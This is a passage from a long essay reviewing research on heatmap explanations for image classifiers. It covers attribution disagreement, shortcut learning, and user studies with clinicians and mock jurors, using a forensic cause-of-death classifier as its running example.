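The same method can also give different explanations when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout and finds that different kinds of model can make the same predictions but get different attributions. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also finds classifiers that make the same decisions using different sets of features. For medical images, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which heatmaps were consistently hard to reproduce across network designs.

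Caraker and colleagues have a computer-checked proof of why this happens with correlated features. Suppose two features carry the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run, with a different random seed, a model that relies mostly on the second. A feature ranking can then stay the same across runs only if it is wrong about some of the models or calls the two features a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

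Those datasets were not images, but the same thing could happen with photographs. If the sheet under the body and the skin both predicted drowning, one training run might produce a classifier that relies on the sheet, while another might produce one that relies on the skin. Faithful heatmaps of the two classifiers would then mark different areas. A developer who published the heatmap from only one run would hide this real difference between the classifiers.

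*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model, whereas Sarpong and Commey think that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method answers a different one. Their view fits the earlier example of the two marks on the skin, but it doesn't account for every disagreement. When Grad-CAM and HiResCAM disagreed about the modified VGG16, Grad-CAM was misleading.

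*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, advises against trusting any single explanation without further checks when methods strongly disagree. But methods that agree can all be wrong. Developers can also train a model for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to make the amount of disagreement an adjustable setting during training. Users might find such a model less confusing, but they could no longer treat agreement between the methods as independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

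### Explanations between opposing parties

A developer debugging a model can look at several conflicting heatmaps and follow up whichever seems useful. The situation is different when the person giving the explanation wants the decision to stand and the person receiving it wants to overturn it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such settings adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Their standard example is a bank that must explain to an applicant why it refused a loan.

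They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even within the limited data it receives. The bank can therefore choose among several defensible explanations without lying. It can choose the method, its settings and often the reference data to which the method compares the applicant. In one of their small invented datasets, changing only the reference data shifted almost all of the importance from one feature to another.

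The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same medical data. The models agreed in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they agreed. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

Bordt and colleagues argue that if several quantities all pass for "the explanation", the provider can pick the most convenient one. In their view, the objection that the methods measure different things and shouldn't be expected to match supports this argument.

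Their examples use tables of data, but the argument also applies to photographs. Take the earlier classifier that needs two marks and has a score of min(a, b). Let a = 1 be the strength of a ligature mark and b = 3 the strength of a background cue. The prosecution could present integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which gives the ligature mark all the credit. The defence could present SHAP values, which give half the credit to the background cue. Both calculations would be correct, and a judge would have no mathematical reason to prefer one map to the other.

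The two sides could agree on a method before anyone sees the results. That would prevent them from choosing a method because its map favours them, but the agreed method might still be the wrong one for the dispute.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the classifier test its decisions directly and ignore the provider's explanations. In this example, the examiner could replace the background and leave the neck unchanged. The score would drop from 1 to 0, showing that the classifier needed the background cue, whatever either heatmap shows. The examiner would also need a realistic way to alter the photograph. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know how many of the legally important properties an examiner could assess this way.

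## Can a heatmap reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on what the classifier should be judging. A model that relies on one can do well on test pictures from the same source and fail elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the performance in 1911. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture.

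Heatmaps have helped expose similar shortcuts in image classifiers. In the best-known cases, researchers then confirmed the finding as Pfungst did, by changing the suspected cue and checking whether the answers changed.

### A tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes a statistical summary of many small patches of a picture and passes it to a support vector machine. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

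Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for the neural network and the Fisher vector model using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the model and divides it among the inputs at each step in proportion to their contribution. The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap mostly marked the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. They then found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

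The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer became "horse".

The tag accounts for only part of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those came from jumping competitions, and in them the classifier relied on the hurdles.

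Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and still missed another shortcut. The network needed square inputs, so a program had padded the pictures at the edges, and the network had learned to use the padding on aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue. They discovered this only when they computed heatmaps for the whole collection and had a program group similar ones together. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

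### Markers on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a kind of classifier that several groups had published early in the pandemic. The negative chest X-rays in the training data came from one American hospital's collection of 112,120, and the positive ones came from a collection of 408 gathered from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, and the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

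On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the model lost half of its predictive performance. This suggested that it relied on something specific to the original sources. The drop didn't show what that was, but the heatmaps provided candidates. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the left or right side of the body.

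The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, the swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. To check whether editing alone could cause this, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative patient's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

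The heatmaps saved the researchers from trying thousands of possible edits. But a heatmap colours a lung and a diaphragm the same way. To see that the diaphragm was suspicious, the researchers had to know what radiologists look at and where the X-rays came from.

Some shortcuts affect the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each check a dataset for one possible shortcut. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID X-rays. This method only finds shortcuts that somebody has thought to check for.

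Shortcuts remain common. The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts that medical models use.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Published successes don't show how often heatmaps find shortcuts, because a missed shortcut usually leaves nothing to publish. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted shortcuts themselves in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For a classifier that had to sort hand X-rays by bone age, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

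They then checked whether the model had learned the shortcut by adding it to pictures from other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the class with the shortcut. They called the model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays. The numbers are structural similarity scores, where 1 means two maps are identical. The ideal map marks only the tag.

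| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on pictures with the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on pictures with the tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, on pictures without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the model relied on it. But the second row is not much lower, so the maps also tended to mark the tag when the model did not use it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound model. None of the methods reliably showed that the model depended on the background blur.

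The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and has only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The scores alone don't establish that, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean that the maps looked only weakly alike. But a user with just one model has no normal model to compare it with, and so would not know that the maps were unusual.

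The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without a warning or an explanation, the median rating was 4 for both the normal and the spurious model. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, it was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one. The heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but the spurious model's median rating was still at the midpoint of the scale, and a warning did not lower it.

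Only the participants who had received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, so it works well only when the user already suspects a particular concept.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 on the measure used in the first row, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed measuring how well a second classifier could predict from a heatmap whether the model being explained relied on a shortcut.

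Researchers trained 100 models that used a planted shortcut and 100 that did not, on pictures of simple shapes, for each of three shortcuts. A second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 of these models, then judged whether each of the other 60 used the shortcut. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcuts, often in a form people could not see.

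This weakens the claim that heatmaps are uninformative about unknown shortcuts, but it does not give developers a usable detector. To train the second classifier, the researchers needed dozens of models that they knew relied on the shortcut, and a developer who could build those would already know which shortcut to look for.

### Where and what

The copyright tag and the laterality marker were easy to recognise as shortcuts because each appeared in a different part of the image from the proper evidence. Often a shortcut and the evidence overlap. In *DRDarkNet*'s heatmaps for choking, for example, colour on the neck could mean that the model responded to a ligature mark or only to the neck itself.

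High accuracy doesn't show that the classifier relied on injuries either. It found 95.72% of the choking photographs, and 95.72% of its "choking" labels were correct. Suppose that a neck was visible in 310 of the 327 choking photographs and in only 15 photographs of other deaths. A program that labelled every photograph showing a neck as "choking" would then find 94.8% of the choking photographs, and 95.4% of its "choking" labels would be correct. The counts of 310 and 15 are invented, because the paper does not break down the photographs by body region.

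The developers acknowledge that body region may have helped the classifier, but point out that forensic experts also consider where an injury is when they interpret it. That is fair, since a mark around the neck means something different from a mark around the wrist, but an expert would not diagnose choking from an uninjured neck. The developers also report that most errors involved injuries that looked alike or were in adjacent body areas, which further suggests that location mattered.

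They plan to isolate the region of interest in future work. This would remove much of the background, but the cropped image would still show the neck. Experience with chest X-rays suggests that other biases can remain too. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a model by Bassi and Attux that first separated the lungs from the rest of the image. Its heatmaps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but further experiments revealed a bias from the databases.

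*Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated media, proposes that forensic systems should state which signal they detected, how they measured it and why it indicates manipulation. A comparable statement for the autopsy classifier would name a ligature mark and give its width and course around the neck.

### An experiment for the neck

Researchers could find out what the classifier relies on by varying the mark, the neck and the background separately. They would start with photographs of choking victims who were not in the training data. They would edit one copy of each photograph to replace the mark with realistic skin, and another to replace only the background with one from a stabbing case. They would also add the mark to the forearm in a photograph of a stabbing victim, and collect unedited photographs of necks with stab wounds.

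The table shows when the answer would be "choking" if the classifier relied entirely on one thing.

| Photograph | Any ligature mark | A ligature mark on a neck | Any neck | The background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choking case, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choking case, mark removed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choking case, background from a stabbing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stab wound on a neck | No | No | Yes | No |
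| Mark transplanted onto a forearm | Yes | No | No | No |

A pathologist would want to see the pattern in the second column of answers, which combines the injury with its location. The published heatmaps come from cases like those in the first row, where all four explanations predict the same answer.

A real classifier probably uses a mixture of cues, so the researchers would have to count how often each change alters the voted answer. They would also need a control for the editing itself, as DeGrave and colleagues had with their random patches, and could replace an equally large area of unmarked skin in the same photograph. If removing the mark changed the answer in 80 of 100 photographs and the control edit changed it in 10, the mark would clearly matter. If the figures were 12 and 10, the classifier would hardly be using it.

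Unedited photographs of necks with other injuries have no editing artefacts, but they may differ from choking photographs in other ways, such as the amount of blood. Edited photographs keep everything else the same, so the two kinds of test would complement each other.

### Camera traces or scene content

Investigators sometimes need to identify the camera that recorded a video. Small manufacturing defects leave a characteristic pattern in a camera's images, which Florida International University describes as a fingerprint. A classifier can learn this pattern, but it can also learn what each camera happened to film. If one phone in the training data recorded mostly gardens, the classifier can use greenery to identify that phone.

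Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026), from the same university, used explanations to look for this problem in *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*. They examined two leading models for identifying a video's source camera. Both models were accurate, but they found that the areas with the most influence did not stay in the same places and were affected by the video's content. They conclude that this raises concerns about forensic reliability.

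This is a better use of explanations than showing a few convincing examples, because the models could fail the check. The result still has more than one possible cause. The models may have relied on the scene, or the explanations may have been unfaithful. The models may also have used the fingerprint properly but found it in different places, since it is easier to detect in bright, smooth areas than in dark or heavily textured ones.

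Filming the same scenes with every camera would help to separate these possibilities, because the content could no longer reveal the camera. Another option is to test on new scenes. *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) contains about 13,000 photographs from more than 120 cameras, with the training and test photographs taken in different scenarios. A model that had only learned what each camera usually photographed should then do badly.

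### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even perfect reliability and perfectly faithful heatmaps would not show that a classifier works the way the phenomenon does. Reliability is how well the model's answers match what happened in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither comparison examines the causes or mechanisms that produced the outcomes.

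Their argument applies even to a model that is always right and uses no shortcut. Two programs can multiply whole numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up the answer in a table. A faithful explanation of either program would not show how a person multiplies. Similarly, a classifier could name every cause of death correctly through a computation quite unlike a pathologist's reasoning.

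A developer might respond by building the model so that its steps have to follow the known causes. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the real structure. But the developer would have built that structure in from outside knowledge, and the explanation would only repeat it. The model could still work in its own way below the level of detail that the developer specified.

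They also accept that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct predictions, since a good record is enough for that. Heatmaps can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to investigate by other means. But the argument counts against *DRDarkNet*'s claim that its predictions rest on injury characteristics "consistent with medico-legal reasoning", because that claim is about how the model reaches its answers.

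The most practically important case is a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both of their datasets, so a test at a new hospital might not expose a model that relied on positioning. Oh and Jin consider the extreme case, in which positioning matches the diagnosis in every population that anyone could test. A model that used positioning and a model that used signs of disease would then give identical answers on all the available data, and collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

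A faithful heatmap might help distinguish the two models if they relied on different parts of the picture, but someone would still have to know which part showed the disease. If both cues were in the same place, as with the neck and the ligature mark, the heatmap might not help at all.

Oh and Jin point out that a single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person could decide the question. By assumption, ordinary data contains no such patient, so researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. For the autopsy classifier, a photograph of a stab wound on a neck could serve the same purpose, and forensic institutes probably already have some.

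## Do heatmaps help people judge a classifier's answers?

A heatmap might help the person looking at it despite known faults, or fail to help even if it is faithful to the model. User studies have measured whether people like heatmaps, believe the answers that come with them, can predict what the model will do, and accept its right answers while rejecting its wrong ones. Success on one of these measures has been a poor predictor of success on the others. For a pathologist supervising a cause-of-death classifier, rejecting wrong answers matters most.

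### Liking and belief

People generally like heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. Ratings like these don't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured both opinions and performance in 19 online studies of 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average they wanted 6.2% more accuracy for identifying birds, 8.2% for a grocery checkout and 10.9% for a self-driving car, so they would have given up the most accuracy for an explanation where mistakes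 are most dangerous.

The researchers measured belief by showing people photographs of birds, each with a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction but without the species name. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They had no comparison group without heatmaps, because with the names hidden, that group would have had no basis for judging the answers. The result therefore shows that the maps were a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not that they caused the belief.

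In a harder task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same bird, each for a different species, and had to pick the one for the correct species, with a 25% chance of guessing right. They were right 71.2% of the time when the model's own answer was correct but 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps did not help them correct the model's mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell slightly once they learned their scores.

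*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which they give unreliably. This objection mainly concerns HIVE's tests of a different kind of explanation, and it hardly affects the four-way choice, where each answer was either right or wrong. A more serious limitation is that the participants were not bird experts.

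### Predicting the model

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people do this, using 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and the model's answers, either with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One group saw maps that marked conspicuous parts of the picture and were made without using the model, in case any overlay made people pay more attention.

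In the first of three tasks, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly in the last round.

| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
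|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map that ignores the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves, though the effect was smaller. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

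Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Once people saw the colour on the snow, they could guess the rule. With the foxes, the marked areas looked much alike in both classes, so knowing the location didn't help. The researchers measured this similarity and found that the heatmaps became less useful as it rose. The explanation is plausible but not established, since the study had only three tasks. Faithfulness, measured by a deletion test, did not predict usefulness, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative.

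If the explanation is right, heatmaps could help a pathologist notice that a classifier relies on the sheet under the body. They would help much less when the right place to look is the same for both answers, as when telling stab wounds from gunshot wounds.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's answers were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the answer and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people judged 84.79% of the answers correctly without a heatmap and up to 88.77% with one. A simple rule that accepted every answer above a certain confidence scored 80.79%.

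Some of that improvement may have had nothing to do with explaining the classifier. One of the three kinds of heatmap came from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture, so it contained no information about the classifier. People who saw it still beat the simple rule by at least 6 percentage points, while people who saw no heatmap beat it by 4.

The benefit disappeared when people checked dog breeds. The simple rule scored 81.14%, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. They scored 82.88% when they saw the three most similar training pictures of the predicted breed. But when the researchers altered the dog pictures to fool the classifier, both heatmaps and similar pictures tended to make people agree with its wrong answers.

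Findings about lay people judging dogs may not apply much to professionals judging wounds. The closest evidence is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

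| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for such models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density. This was a favourable test for heatmaps, since they highlighted the wrong places and the clinicians had the training to notice. Even so, most of the damage remained, and the heatmaps recovered only an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result does not rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no support for relying on heatmaps as a safeguard.

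The best result for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). They randomly assigned 48 Siemens factory workers and 113 American radiologists to work with either an AI score alone or the score and a heatmap. The workers looked for defects on 200 circuit boards, and the radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed.

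| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers improved on every measure. The radiologists found no more lesions than they did without heatmaps, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. They improved only by raising fewer false alarms on healthy lungs, because the heatmaps made them more willing to accept the AI's correct answers.

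The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% is therefore based on very few X-rays and may be chance. If the rates hold, and the AI gets 100 of 1,000 X-rays wrong, radiologists with heatmaps would accept about 87 more correct answers and about seven more wrong ones. That is a good trade if all mistakes are equally serious, but in a criminal case, wrongly accepting "stabbing" could be far worse than wrongly doubting it.

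The factory heatmaps also had an advantage over most others because they marked where a circuit board differed from a faultless one. The coloured area was itself the suspected defect, so a worker could see at a glance whether a component was missing. Someone looking at a wound margin coloured red cannot check the classifier's answer this way.

More recent evidence is mixed. The 2026 review also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), which reviews a much wider range of studies, found that people did better with AI in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had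 both good and bad effects.

### Marking the same place as a radiologist

Researchers often test medical heatmaps without users, by checking whether they mark the same place a radiologist would. Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM located findings better than the other six, but all seven did worse than radiologists.

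*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer comparisons. On 520 findings, radiologists marked a point inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% for a vision transformer. The results depended heavily on the finding. For enlarged hearts in one of the datasets, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the outline 96.4% of the time.

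A heatmap's peak can fall outside the outlined disease for different reasons. Suppose a classifier correctly reports a collapsed lung, but the peak is on the shoulder. The network may have used the lung while Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the shoulder, the kind of error it made with the modified VGG16. Or the map may be correct and the model at fault because it used the shoulder, like the COVID classifier that DeGrave and colleagues studied. The network may also have used a genuine sign of disease outside the outline. An overlap score counts all of these as the same failure. Telling them apart would require editing the lung and the shoulder separately.

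A hit is ambiguous too, because a map that always peaked near the middle of the picture would find most enlarged hearts.

Another approach is to compare heatmaps with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists also look at areas to rule things out, so a match doesn't show that a model used the evidence that settled the diagnosis.

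Heatmaps that mark the right place don't seem to help users much either. Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard measures of location accuracy with how well people judged the classifier's answers and found weak correlations, from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues found no stronger correlation with Grad-CAM.

### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that critics of these explanations demand too much. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this prevents them from giving real understanding or making patients safer. They point out that human experts often give explanations that don't match the process by which they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway.

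They then describe three ways in which an imperfect explanation can help:

- **Understanding.** Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. In the same way, an inaccurate explanation may help a doctor predict how a system's output would change if the patient's data were different. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations had this effect.
- **Accuracy.** Doctors and AI may make better decisions together when the doctors see explanations. Their main evidence is the radiology experiment by Senoner and colleagues.
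- **Justification.** An explanation can be part of a doctor's reasons for a decision, when combined with information about how the developers designed the system, what data they used and how reliable it is.

They concede that explanations can be biased and can encourage people to rely on AI too much, but say the same is true of human explanations. Developers could reduce the risk by making users record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or by showing several explanations. They regard the black box problem as several problems that need different remedies, and don't claim that post-hoc explanations solve it.

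The argument about understanding holds up fairly well. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps helped people predict the model in two tasks out of three, without anyone having to show that the maps replicated the model's computation. But scientists usually know roughly where an idealised model breaks down, while a person looking at a heatmap of two similar foxes gets no warning that the map has stopped being useful.

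The claim about accuracy is also partly right. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, so they can help. However, Hatherley and colleagues also use this experiment to argue that heatmaps help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They quote a statement from the paper's discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists, the group relevant to medicine, overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues similarly found that heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models.

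The justification for trusting a classifier's answer seems to come mostly from information other than the heatmap. If a doctor knows that a system was right in 95% of similar cases, she has a reason to take its answer seriously with or without a heatmap. A heatmap that looks equally convincing for right and wrong answers adds very little to that reason.

A hospital or forensic institute deciding whether to switch the overlay on needs to know whether its own staff make better decisions with it than without it. The answer has varied with the task, the users and the kind of heatmap. The comparison with human experts, who may also be biased, doesn't help much with that decision either.

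### Mock jurors

A jury is in a weaker position than a radiologist because jurors usually cannot judge the picture themselves. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, studied how jurors might respond to an algorithm that compares the scratches on two bullets and gives a match score between 0 and 1. They asked 569 people in the United States to read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence was a comparison between a bullet and the defendant's gun.

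The researchers varied whether the firearms examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result, whether the testimony included the algorithm, and whether it included pictures. The pictures showed things like a gun barrel, scratch patterns and grids of match scores. None was a heatmap explaining an image classifier's decision, so the study is only indirect evidence about how jurors would treat one.

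The pictures and the algorithm made no detectable difference to how credible, reliable or scientific people found the evidence, but the study may have missed an effect. On a seven-point scale, 89% of participants put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two categories, which left hardly any room for a picture to raise it. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam with a class average of 95, which cannot separate the excellent students from the fairly good ones.

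When the examiner reported a match, 62% of participants voted to convict, compared with 7% for an inconclusive result and 5% for no match. So participants paid attention to the examiner's conclusion, even though they rated almost any evidence as reliable. They also said they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's own comparison.

Earlier research on whether pictures sway people's judgments is mixed. Rogers and Vanderplas cite one experiment in which photographs that proved nothing made people more likely to believe claims about their own past actions, but also a series of studies in which uninformative brain images had no effect on mock jurors.

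The algorithm in the bullet study always agreed with the examiner, so participants had no mistakes to catch. They also read transcripts alone and did not deliberate. The researchers suggest that future studies use tougher cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions, which should lower the near-maximum ratings. A study of heatmaps would also need to include cases where the classifier is wrong and show the overlay to only half of the jurors.

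## Would a model built to be interpretable do better?

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, developers should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and build models whose computation people can follow. The explanation of an answer is then the calculation that produced it, so nobody has to test whether the two match. Rudin also rejects as a myth many developers' assumption that such models are less accurate. A pathologist would need to know whether she is right, because an interpretable model that is often wrong is of little use.

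### Three rules against 130 factors

Her strongest evidence comes from tables of data in which each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. COMPAS, the program that US courts used to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
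2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this problem in under a minute.

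A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is a fairly weak comparison because experts designed it by hand. Rudin's other examples compare models that were all built with machine learning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. A 2018 credit-scoring competition required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

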